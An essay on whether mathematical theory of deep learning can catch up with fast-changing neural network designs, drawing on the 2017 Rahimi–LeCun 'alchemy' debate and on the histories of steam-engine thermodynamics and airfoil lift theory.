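# Deep learning theory and the rapid change of neural network designs

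## The steam engine comparison and the objection from changing designs

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. It underlies most current systems that recognise images or produce text. Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically why these networks learn as well as they do, and to predict how a network will behave before anyone builds it. So far the theory trails the practice. Dan Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin concede near the start of their textbook, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), that practitioners "have far outpaced the theorists".

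Defenders of deep learning often argue that technology usually works before anyone can explain it, as steam engines and aeroplanes did. One objection is that engines and wings kept their basic form long enough for scientists to study them, whereas researchers replace neural network designs within years. A theory of one design may therefore be ready only after people have stopped using that design.

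### The exchange of December 2017

The steam engine comparison became popular largely because of a dispute among machine learning researchers. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper on kernel machines. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi complained that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he argued that alchemists made real discoveries, in metallurgy and glass-making for instance, but the Scientific Revolution still had to dismantle 2,000 years of their theories. The parallel worried him because machine learning had begun to play a part in health care and public debate.

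Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research and a pioneer of neural networks for images, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineering artifacts, he wrote, "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and radio before information theory. He argued that this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.

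LeCun also described how insisting on theory first led researchers to drop neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. The networks worked, but they came with no guarantee that training would converge. He compared blaming practitioners for the missing theory to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later analysed it.

Rahimi answered within hours, in a milder tone. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he denied that the field's problem was a shortage of theory. He wanted simple experiments and theorems, because researchers talked about entire models at once and newcomers had no small building blocks to learn from. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that the speakers had in mind the controlled experiments of physicists and were "not asking the field to slow down its pace of innovation".

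So both sides accepted that explanation lags behind invention, and neither wanted less invention. None of these texts discusses whether theory can catch up while designs keep changing. Synced also reports LeCun's separate reason for doubt, which is that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, just as no general formula solves the motion of three bodies under gravity.

The comparison has since become common, and people draw opposite lessons from it. In Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* (January 2019), Hanin expected theory to do for neural networks what thermodynamics did for engines. LeCun repeated his precedents when Facebook AI (2021) announced the textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites steam and flight again. But *Why the Valuable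 Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) also starts from Watt and concludes that practice "may permanently outpace" theory. The history can't settle this disagreement, because in all of the success stories people eventually developed a theory, and the dispute is over whether deep learning resembles those cases.

### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The formula consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. In a fully connected network, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights and constants are the parameters. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer.

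Training starts from random parameters. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) notes that researchers mostly use stochastic gradient descent or its variant Adam, which estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time.

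The architecture is the fixed pattern of operations in the network, as distinct from the parameters it learns. The training regime is everything that determines how the parameters get their values: the data, how often each example appears in training, the objective, and the optimizer (the update rule). "Design" covers both, and either can change without the other.

Architectures differ in what they assume about the input. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, a fully connected layer with one unit per pixel needs 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, so even a layer with hundreds of filters has far fewer weights than the fully connected layer. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it occurs. Assumptions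 like these, which are built into a design before it sees any data, are called inductive biases.

For text, engineers long preferred recurrent networks, which process a sequence one piece at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer instead splits the input into tokens (words, fragments of words, patches of an image) and mixes information among them through attention, without a running summary. From each token $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all lists of numbers. Token $i$ receives the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where the weight $a_{ij}$ is larger the better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, and the weights for each token add up to one. These weights depend on the input, whereas a convolutional filter keeps the same weights for every image once training ends. A transformer alternates attention with small fully connected networks that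 process each token separately.

Developers train large language models in several stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The training data therefore change as the model changes, a complication that pretraining on fixed text does not have.

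### Changes in practice since 2012

- **2012:** AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Computer vision researchers had been sceptical of deep learning until then, as The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* recalls, and afterwards they proposed one new architecture after another.
- **2015:** Residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, made it practical to train networks more than 100 layers deep.
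- **2017:** Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, at first for translation.
- **2020:** OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, handled new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. The vision transformer brought the same architecture to images.
- **2024:** OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.
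- **January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1 and its training method. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, counts it as a very big deal because it showed that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behaviour.
- **Late 2026:** Reinforcement learning after pretraining is routine for the most capable language models, and many of them work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools.

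Neural network designs change quickly. In January 2019, the Quanta Magazine article gave the rule of thumb that convolutional networks suit images and recurrent networks suit language. Within two years, transformers had become the standard design for language tasks and had begun to compete with convolutional networks on images.

The list mixes two kinds of change, though. AlexNet, residual networks and the two transformers were new architectures or new uses of an existing one, while R1 was new in how it was trained. A theory about attention could in principle still hold after 2025, but a theory about learning from a fixed data set would need revision.

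### The objection as an argument

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked several researchers why the field had not made progress towards understanding deep learning. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, came close to stating the objection. He answered that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, while the relevant practices had "shifted dramatically" towards models that combine pretrained components, specialised labels and human feedback. Others in the collection rejected the question's premise and listed what they thought the field did understand. The worry persists among theorists. *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* opens with the question of what the point of such theory is in 2026, and whether it had one in the days of residual networks and CIFAR-10, a small set of test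 images.

Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. A theory that explains a working design takes years to build.
2. The theory depends on particular features of that design.
3. Practitioners replace those features in less time than the theory takes.

If all of these hold, the theory is ready only after its subject has gone out of use. The argument depends on whether the lag, the years between a working design and a theory that explains it, is longer than the lifetime of the features the theory assumes. Those features can last far longer than the design as a whole. For example, a theory that assumes only gradient descent has had the same subject for decades, regardless of changes in the use of convolutional networks.

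The conclusion depends on theorists being too slow to explain each design while it is still in use, and history gives little reason to expect them to be faster. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from the early 1700s, but thermodynamics took shape between the 1820s and the 1860s. For neural networks, the length of the lag depends on the starting date. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) dates the first artificial neuron to 1943. If practical importance attracts theorists, as LeCun says, 2012 is the fairer starting point, and the fourteen years since then are short compared with the century or more between Newcomen's engines and thermodynamics.

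If a theory depends on no feature that changes, it still holds when designs are replaced. Hanin hopes for such a theory, comparable to thermodynamics, which applies to engines of any kind. But *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* finds classical learning theory, which covers learning methods in general, too general to explain why deep networks perform well. There is also reason to expect a theory to depend closely on the design. Recht observed that practitioners adjust architectures until gradient descent or Adam can fit them, so a faster optimizer may give worse results on new data. A theory of the optimizer alone would then leave out the architectures that people selected to suit that optimizer.

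Theorists usually respond by starting with simple networks. The textbook that Facebook AI announced in 2021, four years after the transformer, mostly treats fully connected networks and leaves other architectures for later. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a reply to LeCun, defends this approach, arguing that it is sensible to begin with the cases that are easiest to understand and extend the results from there. The objection then applies to the extension, because extending a result from simple networks to current ones also takes time, and the designs in use may have changed before that work is finished.

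People tend to accept the premise about replacement without checking it. Donoho, Monajemi and Papyan (2017), in *Deep Learning Challenge*, told their Stanford students that the key ingredients of deep learning had been in place for 25 to 30 years. Kyunghyun Cho, whom Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, gave the example of vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades on its way back through many layers. Researchers identified the problem in the early 1990s and studied it for a decade, and the remedy, a shortcut past some of the layers, is the one that residual networks use. If the ingredients did stay the same for that long and no full theory appeared, rapid change cannot be the whole reason for its absence. A defender of the objection can reply that few theorists had reason to study them before 2012.

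Refuting a premise would not prove that theory will catch up. It would remove one reason for thinking otherwise, and neural networks might still be too complex for the sort of theory that Rahimi or Hanin wanted. The premises may also hold for one theory and fail for another, so the argument needs testing on particular cases, with the same four questions each time:

1. What was the theory about?
2. Which assumptions tied it to the design of its day?
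3. What changed?
4. What could people still use afterwards?

*Deep stuff about deep learning?* (2015) describes a case from convex optimization, which deals with loss surfaces shaped like a single bowl. Researchers in that field had put much effort into working out how large the steps of gradient descent should be and how quickly they should shrink, but their results assumed this shape. Deep networks do not have such a surface, so "all of this theory goes out of the window". Practitioners kept using gradient steps and found their learning rates largely by trial and error.

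## Steam engines and thermodynamics

Steam engines kept changing while scientists worked out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Thomas Newcomen built the first successful piston engine in 1712, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the founding book of thermodynamics in 1824. Between those dates, engineers changed the force that pushed the piston, the place where the steam condensed, the working pressure and the number of cylinders. A theory that assumed any of those details could have failed to apply to later engines, as the step-size results from convex optimization fail to apply to neural networks. Carnot's theory assumed none of them, and engineers still apply it to kinds of machines that didn't exist in his time.

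### How the engine changed between 1712 and 1840

In Newcomen's mine-pumping engine, steam at roughly atmospheric pressure filled a cylinder below a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. A rocking beam transferred the pull to the pump rods. Because the jet also chilled the cylinder, much of the next charge of steam only reheated the metal.

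James Watt's 1769 patent addressed that waste by letting the steam condense in a separate vessel, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Watt also proposed a wooden case or a jacket of steam to keep the cylinder as hot as the steam entering it, according to the patent text reprinted in *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*.

Around 1800 Richard Trevithick, an engineer from Cornwall, used steam at 40 pounds per square inch or more. The steam pushed the piston directly and then escaped into the air. His engines needed no vacuum or condenser, which made them light enough to drive a carriage.

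Arthur Woolf, another Cornishman, patented a compound engine in 1804. Its steam expanded first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then did more work in a larger one. Jonathan Hornblower had tried two cylinders in the 1780s without beating Watt's engine. Woolf was guided by a mistaken theory. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere, steam at 30 pounds to thirty times, and so on. He therefore made the first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed he looked for leaks in his pistons. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, years of trial and error made the engine more efficient than Watt's, but it cost more and was harder to run.

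A simpler design, the Cornish engine, prevailed in Cornwall. It kept Watt's condenser and a single cylinder but ran on high-pressure steam. A valve cut off the supply early in the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston as it expanded and cooled. Engineers called this "working the steam expansively".

Builders elsewhere were slow to follow. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, finds that Watt's low-pressure engine remained the usual choice in the rest of Britain until at least the late 1840s. The Lancashire engineer William Fairbairn recalled having to bring in high-pressure steam "cautiously, almost insidiously". So the objection is partly right about steam. The best engines changed repeatedly, but an older design could stay in general use for some seventy years, which left plenty of time to study it.

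### Duty, and progress without a theory

Engineers measured an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. Watt introduced the measure, and later writers worked out the duty of older engines from surviving records, as William Pole did in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). The engineer John Smeaton had surveyed fifteen Newcomen engines around Newcastle in 1769. Their duty averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 million to 7.44 million, so engines of one type differed by more than a factor of two.

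Builders had little idea why. Pole describes how they made the fireplace smaller and then larger again, led the flame around the boiler in a spiral, and even tried boilers of granite. In 1778 a committee tested two engines at the Poldice mine in Cornwall for comparison with Watt's, and got about 7.04 million.

*The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* reports that a good marine engine of about 1890 burned 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, about a fifth of what Watt's engine needed. Watt's engine therefore burned around 7.5 pounds, which corresponds to a duty of about 25 million.

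The fullest record comes from Cornwall, where coal was expensive because it came by sea from Wales. In 1811 the mine owners began paying for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, in which the mine engineer Joel Lean listed the duty and technical details of the county's pumping engines. Duty was around 20 million when the reports began. By about 1840 the leading engines reached around 90 million, and ordinary good ones about 55 million.

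Duty converts into thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's heat that ends up as useful work. The conversion needs a weight for the bushel and a heating value for the coal. With 94 pounds per bushel, 14,000 British thermal units (Btu) per pound (about 32.6 megajoules per kilogram), and 778 foot-pounds of work per Btu, a bushel holds about 1.02 billion foot-pounds:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{duty}}{94 \times 14{,}000 \times 778} \approx \frac{\text{duty}}{1.02\ \text{billion}}$$

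| Engine | Duty (millions) | Thermal efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, Newcastle, average of 1769 | 5.59 | 0.5% |
| Watt's engine, rough estimate | 25 | 2.4% |
| Leading Cornish engines, about 1840 | 90 | 8.8% |

Some writers of the time took the bushel as 88 pounds. That would lift the last figure to 9.4% and the others in proportion.

Efficiency thus rose about sixteenfold in seventy years, although engineers had no sound theory of heat engines. Nuvolari credits much of the Cornish progress to the shared data. Engineers could see which designs did well, copy them, and try small changes. Duty climbed quickly from 1811 until about 1846 and then levelled off. The published figures can't have been the only cause. Coal was expensive, so the mines had a strong reason to save fuel, and many investors held shares in several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Kitsikopoulos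 (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, also points to the period's many inventions and the growing number of engineers competent to apply them.

The accepted theory of heat sometimes misled engineers. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used it to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Duties in the Cornish reports were already well above that, so he concluded that the reports must be wrong.

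### Carnot's argument of 1824

Carnot asked how much work a given quantity of heat can yield, and whether some other fluid would do better than steam. He wanted an answer for every possible heat engine. *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton, 2021) traces this ambition to Carnot's father, Lazare, who published a general theory of ordinary machines in 1783. Lazare Carnot showed that machines are most efficient when their parts never collide abruptly, whatever those parts are. His son looked for the equivalent of an abrupt collision in a heat engine, and found it in heat that passes from a hot body to a much colder one without doing any work.

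An engine that avoids this loss works between a hot body and a cold body, each of which stays at a constant temperature. Carnot imagined air in a cylinder with a piston, going through a cycle of four steps:

1. The air touches the hot body and expands. It takes in heat and stays at the hot temperature.
2. The air, now isolated, expands further and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives up heat and stays at the cold temperature.
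4. The piston compresses the air, again isolated, until it is back at the hot temperature and its original volume.

The air is hotter during expansion than during compression, so it does more work as it expands than is needed to compress it, and the cycle produces net work. Heat flows only between bodies at practically equal temperatures, so a very slight change is enough to reverse every step. In reverse, the engine consumes the same amount of work and carries the same heat from the cold body back to the hot one, like a refrigerator.

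Suppose this reversible engine produces 20 units of work from 100 units of heat, and someone claims to have a better engine that produces 25 units from the same heat. The better engine could use 20 of its 25 units to drive the reversible engine backwards, which would return all 100 units of heat to the hot body. The only change would be 5 units of leftover work, and the pair could repeat this forever without fuel. Carnot took it as established that such perpetual motion is impossible, so no engine working between those two temperatures can produce more work from the same heat than a reversible one.

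The argument places no conditions on how the rival engine works, so the maximum efficiency doesn't depend on the design of the valves and cylinders. It doesn't depend on the fluid either. If one reversible engine uses steam and another uses air, neither can be more efficient than the other, so their efficiencies must be equal. The maximum depends only on the two temperatures. Carnot checked this against published measurements. For 1,000 units of heat falling by one degree near 78 °C, he calculated 1.230 units of work with alcohol vapour and 1.212 with steam.

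No one can build the reversible engine. Norton points out that the idea is contradictory if taken literally, since the air must be in balance with its surroundings at every moment and still move through the cycle. A real engine could approach reversibility only by running extremely slowly. The reversible engine gives engineers a limit to measure against, but they still have to find a practical design.

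### A wrong theory of heat and a result that survived it

Like most scientists of his time, Carnot thought of heat as caloric, an indestructible fluid. He thought caloric drives an engine by falling from a high temperature to a low one, as water drives a wheel by falling from a height, and that the engine uses none of it up.

The mistake is visible in his rough estimate that the heat from one kilogram of carbon could in principle raise 3,920 tonnes of water by one metre. By the modern conversion between heat and work, the heat he assumed for that kilogram could raise only about 2,990 tonnes. His estimate of the work exceeded the energy in the fuel, and he could not have discovered this from the caloric theory.

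In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that work can turn into heat. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) rebuilt Carnot's theory on this basis. In their version, an engine takes in heat $Q_h$ from the hot body, turns part of it into work $W$, and releases the rest, $Q_c$, to the cold body, so that $W = Q_h - Q_c$.

Carnot's proof had to be repaired after his picture of heat was abandoned. Suppose the reversible engine takes in 100 units of heat, does 20 units of work and releases 80 units of heat. A better engine might do the same work while taking in only 80 units and releasing 60. If it drives the reversible engine backwards, the hot body loses 80 units and gains 100, while the cold body gains 60 and loses 80. No energy has been created, so the ban on perpetual motion no longer rules out the better engine. But 20 units of heat have moved from cold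 to hot with no net work to drive them. Clausius made it a separate law that this cannot happen, the second law of thermodynamics. This law rules out the better engine, so Carnot's conclusion still holds.

Thomson also defined an absolute temperature scale, on which the heats that a reversible engine takes in and releases are in the same ratio as the two temperatures. This gives the modern formula for the limit, with temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273):

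$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{W}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{Q_c}{Q_h} \le 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

For a condenser at 40 °C and a boiler at 100 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. With the boiler at 150 °C, it rises to 1 − 313/423, or 26%. These limits are fractions of the heat that reaches the steam, whereas the efficiencies in the table above are fractions of all the heat in the coal, including what escapes up the chimney.

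The theory also explained why the earlier inventions had worked. Water under higher pressure boils at a higher temperature, so Trevithick's steam started hotter. In the Cornish engine, the steam cooled by pushing the piston, so less of its heat went unused into the condenser. Watt's separate condenser kept hot steam away from cold metal, preventing the direct flow of heat that Carnot wanted to avoid.

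### When the theory reached the builders

LeCun correctly places Watt before Carnot, but Carnot's theory took another generation to affect practice. ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, quotes the physicist Eric Mendoza as saying of Carnot's work that "apparently hardly anyone bought the book". Émile Clapeyron, a French railway engineer, put Carnot's argument into calculus and diagrams in 1834. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, neither he nor his colleagues seem to have seen a practical use for it. Decades after Watt had recommended insulating cylinders, builders still insulated them or left them bare as they pleased.

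In 1849 Thomson used Carnot's theory, still in its caloric form, to calculate that a record-setting engine at the Fowey Consols mine delivered 57.5% of the work of a perfect engine operating between the same temperatures, while common engines in Lancashire delivered 8.6%. Engineers could rank these engines by duty, but they needed the theory to determine how much improvement was still possible.

William Rankine, professor of engineering at Glasgow, did most to bring the theory to engineers. He explained the efficiency rule in ordinary language at a scientific meeting in 1854 and set out the whole subject in *A Manual of the Steam Engine and Other Prime Movers* in 1859. John Elder, a Glasgow builder of marine engines in Rankine's circle, patented a compound engine for ships with his partner in 1853. Their steamer *Valparaiso* burned 25% less coal than a comparable ship with single-cylinder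 engines.

This is the best early case of theory guiding design, but a modest one. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* says only that Elder probably took Rankine's advice to surround the cylinders with steam jackets. Hornblower had built a two-cylinder engine seventy years earlier, so the theory gave Elder reasons to revive and improve an old design. His customer, a shipping line on the Pacific coast of South America, also had a strong motive to save coal, which had to come by sailing ship on a round trip of 19,000 miles.

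Baracca (2023), in *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, describes the same shift on a larger scale. He argues that technique came before science and prepared the way for it in the first phase of industrialisation, and that the relationship reversed in the second half of the nineteenth century. Rudolf Diesel's engine of the 1890s fits his account. Diesel started from Carnot's cycle and tried to design an engine close to it, but had to give up parts of the plan to make it run.

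### Turbines, internal combustion and what stayed fixed

By then engines were changing more deeply than they had between Newcomen and Carnot. Nikolaus Otto's engine of 1876 burned its fuel inside the cylinder, so it needed no boiler. In Charles Parsons's turbine of 1884, steam turned a shaft by flowing past rows of blades instead of pushing a piston. Carnot's limit applies to both. A turbine that takes in steam at 550 °C and has a condenser at 30 °C can't turn more than 1 − 303/823, or 63%, of its heat into work, whatever the shape of its blades.

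Carnot had foreseen some of this. In 1824 he noted that air, unlike steam, could take its heat from fuel burning inside it. He also suggested that the hot air leaving such an engine might heat a steam boiler, an arrangement many gas-fired power stations now use.

His cycle, on the other hand, turned out to be less useful than his limit. As Scientific American's *Sadi Carnot* notes, the cycle is not the ideal one for most modern engines. In a petrol engine the temperature climbs while the fuel burns, whereas Carnot's air takes in all its heat at one temperature. Engineers therefore analyse an idealised petrol engine with a different formula:

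$$\text{efficiency} = 1 - \frac{1}{r^{\,\gamma - 1}}$$

Here $r$ is the ratio by which the piston compresses the gas, and $\gamma$ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. A compression ratio of 10 gives an efficiency of 60%. This formula depends on the engine's design and would be meaningless for a steam turbine. But engineers derived it from the same laws of thermodynamics, so they only had to apply those laws to the new engine.

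Other knowledge about steam engines was far more specific to the machine. Three years after Carnot's book, Thomas Tredgold published *The Steam Engine*, which covered the furnace, the boiler and the other parts one at a time. Norton describes its advice on the width of steam passages. A wider passage lost less pressure but let the steam cool more. Builders needed this guidance and could not have got it from Carnot. The book was long the standard work, but it would have been of little use to someone designing a petrol engine.

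Every steam engine, from Newcomen's to the turbine, takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. Carnot could build his theory on that description because it covered every engine and because success had a simple measure, the work obtained from a given amount of heat. Engineers did not wait for a theory before building steam engines, but Carnot's work shows that a theory can outlast the designs of its day if it starts from a task they all share. Neural networks share the task of learning from data, but it is much less clear what single quantity, if any, could measure their success as work per unit of heat did for engines.

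## Wing sections and the theory of lift

An airfoil, or wing section, is the outline of a wing sliced from front edge to rear edge. Designers have replaced the usual airfoil several times since the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, yet engineering students still learn a theory of lift that dates mostly from before 1925. Carnot's limit holds for heat engines of any design, but to apply the theory of lift, engineers have to put the wing's outline into the formulas. When the outline changes, they redo the calculation using the same theory.

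LeCun's claim that the aeroplane came before aerodynamics is right in that the first builders worked without the theory, though the two arrived close together. According to *Classic Airfoil Theory*, a university textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle, the Wrights were surprised to find no aerodynamic theory in 1900. The first correct calculation of lift appeared in Germany in 1902, but it did not help the first builders. Most of the theory was complete about twenty years later, so theory lagged behind practice by far less than it had with steam.

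### Changes of shape from 1903 to the 1960s

The Wrights used thin, slightly curved wings. Early wind tunnel tests favored such shapes because they used small models at low speeds, where thin sections perform better than they do at full size. During the First World War, German engineers found that thicker sections reduced the sudden loss of lift that affected thin wings. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (Greydanus, 2020) links this discovery to the Fokker Dr.I, a German triplane fighter.

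In the United States, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became part of NASA, was responsible for improving airfoils. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airfoils*, NACA admitted in its first report on the subject, in 1917, that most of the work was trial and error. In 1933 it published Report 460, a catalogue of 78 related airfoils, which designers drew on for the DC-3 airliner and the B-17 bomber.

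Laminar-flow sections followed around 1940. Their thickest point is far back, so air flows smoothly over more of the surface. The P-51 Mustang fighter was the first aircraft to use one. In 1965 Richard Whitcomb of NASA developed the supercritical section for flight close to the speed of sound. Older shapes stayed in service, as older steam engines had, and some light aeroplanes still used a section from the 1933 catalogue more than fifty years later.

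### Circulation and the first correct formula

Air moves faster over the curved top of a wing than under it, and a quantity called circulation is used to explain why and by how much. A popular explanation of lift holds that the air must go faster because it has further to travel over the top, but Starr points out in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a book review, that this is wrong.

To find the circulation, imagine a closed loop around the wing section. Go once around it, multiply the air's speed along the loop by the distance covered, and add up the results. If the air above and below the wing moves equally fast, the two halves cancel and the circulation is zero. If the air above moves faster, something is left over. In 1906 the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski proved that the lift on each metre of wing is

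$$L' = \rho V \Gamma$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ is the speed of flight and $\Gamma$ is the circulation. The shape of the wing does not appear in this formula. It affects the lift only by changing $\Gamma$.

The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta had already found how to calculate $\Gamma$. He worked with an ideal fluid, which has no friction and never changes density. Mathematicians knew the exact flow of such a fluid around a circular cylinder, and Kutta used a mathematical transformation that turns the circle into a simple wing shape and carries the flow along with it. The equations allow any amount of circulation, so he needed one more condition. He took it from observation: air leaves the sharp rear edge of a wing smoothly instead of whipping around it. Only one value of the circulation makes this happen. For a flat plate of chord $c$ (the distance from front edge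 to rear edge), tilted at an angle $\alpha$ to the airstream, it is

$$\Gamma = \pi c V \sin\alpha$$

Engineers usually divide the lift by $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 c$ to get a lift coefficient, which removes the effects of speed, size and air density. With Joukowski's formula, this gives

$$C_l = \frac{\rho V \cdot \pi c V \sin\alpha}{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 c} = 2\pi \sin\alpha \approx 2\pi\alpha$$

for small angles in radians. An angle of 5 degrees is 0.0873 radians, so the predicted coefficient is 0.55. On a wing with a chord of 1.5 metres, flying at 50 metres per second near the ground, that amounts to about 1,230 newtons per metre of span, enough to carry 125 kilograms.

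The same formula applies to any thin symmetric section. One of these is the NACA 0012, whose thickness is 12% of its chord. Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton (1935), in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, a reprint of Report 460, measured an increase of 0.101 in its lift coefficient for each degree. At 5 degrees that comes to 0.505, so the theory is about 9% too high. Older formulas, which Embry-Riddle also gives, were much further out:

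| Source of the value | Lift coefficient at 5 degrees |
|---|---|
| Newton's theory of air striking a surface | 0.015 |
| Lord Rayleigh's theory, 1876 | 0.13 |
| Kutta and Joukowski | 0.55 |
| Wind tunnel, NACA 0012 | 0.505 |

Kutta and Joukowski could treat only the shapes that their transformations produced. Max Munk, a student of the Göttingen engineer Ludwig Prandtl, removed this restriction after he moved to NACA. Munk, in *General Theory of Thin Wing Sections*, showed how to handle any thin section with a gentle curve. His method needs only the mean line, which runs halfway between the upper and lower surfaces. The lift coefficient becomes

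$$C_l = 2\pi(\alpha - \alpha_0), \qquad \alpha_0 = -\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^1 \frac{y(x)}{(1-x)\sqrt{x(1-x)}}\,dx$$

Here $x$ runs from 0 at the front edge to 1 at the rear, $y(x)$ is the height of the mean line as a fraction of the chord, and $\alpha_0$ is the angle at which the wing produces no lift. A curved wing produces lift even when it is level, so its $\alpha_0$ is negative.

Only the function $y(x)$ depends on the design, so a designer who changes the mean line can do the same calculation with a different $y(x)$. For the NACA 2412, whose mean line rises to 2% of the chord, the integral gives −2.08 degrees, and Jacobs and his co-authors measured −1.8. At 5 degrees the predicted lift coefficient is 0.78 and the measured one is 0.69. Hermann Glauert, a British aerodynamicist, later corrected errors in Munk's analysis and made the method easier to use.

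### Friction and wing tips

The frictionless theory comes within 10% of the truth because friction in real air hardly matters outside a very thin boundary layer, which Prandtl had described in 1904. Air that touches a wing sticks to it, and the speed rises across this layer from zero to that of the surrounding stream. Behind a blunt body the layer slows down, reverses and breaks up into vortices, which change the whole flow and make the ideal-fluid calculation useless. A slender, tapering body mostly avoids this. Prandtl notes in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics* that tapering bodies also have the least resistance, so the theory works for the shapes that interest aircraft designers most.

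Friction also explains where the circulation comes from. The circulation around a wing at rest is zero, and Lord Kelvin proved that circulation in a frictionless fluid never changes. When a wing starts to move, air first curls around the rear edge. Friction turns this motion into a vortex, which drifts away behind the wing and leaves an equal and opposite circulation around the wing. Prandtl filmed the process in a water channel.

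In 1918 and 1919 Prandtl extended the theory from sections to complete wings. Near the tips, air escapes from the high pressure below the wing to the low pressure above it, and a vortex trails from each side. These vortices push the air around the wing downwards, which reduces the effective angle and tilts the lift slightly backwards. The backward part is a drag, called induced drag. If the lift tapers off towards the tips in the best possible way, the coefficient of this drag is

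$$C_{D,i} = \frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}$$

where $C_L$ is the lift coefficient of the whole wing and $A$, the aspect ratio, is the span divided by the average chord. Long, narrow wings therefore have less induced drag.

Designers could now change a wing's outline without recalculating everything about its section, and vice versa. The outline, seen from above, determined the induced drag, and the section determined the remaining drag, which comes from friction and from the disturbed air behind the wing.

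### Stall, drag and the wind-tunnel catalogue

Munk wrote that his theory gave "no indication whatsoever of the practical value" of a wing, because it could not predict the section's drag or its true maximum lift.

A wing tilted too far stalls. The boundary layer breaks away from the upper surface, and the lift stops rising and then falls, whereas in the theory it has no maximum and keeps rising. The NACA 0012 reached its highest lift coefficient, 1.53, at 17 degrees, where the formula gives 1.86. The formula also leaves out the large effect of thickness on stalling. The NACA 0006, a symmetric section half as thick, gains lift at almost the same rate per degree but stalls at a coefficient of only 0.88. A designer who relied on the theory would have had no reason to prefer the thicker section, though an aeroplane with the thinner one would have had to land much faster.

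The theory also left part of the drag unexplained. For a wing with the NACA 0012 section and an aspect ratio of 6, flying at a lift coefficient of 0.5, Prandtl's formula gives an induced drag coefficient of 0.013, while the NACA measured the section's own drag coefficient at about 0.010. At half that lift coefficient, as in faster flight, the induced drag coefficient falls to 0.003 but the section's only to 0.009. The theory then accounts for little more than a quarter of the wing's drag, even before the drag of the body and tail is added.

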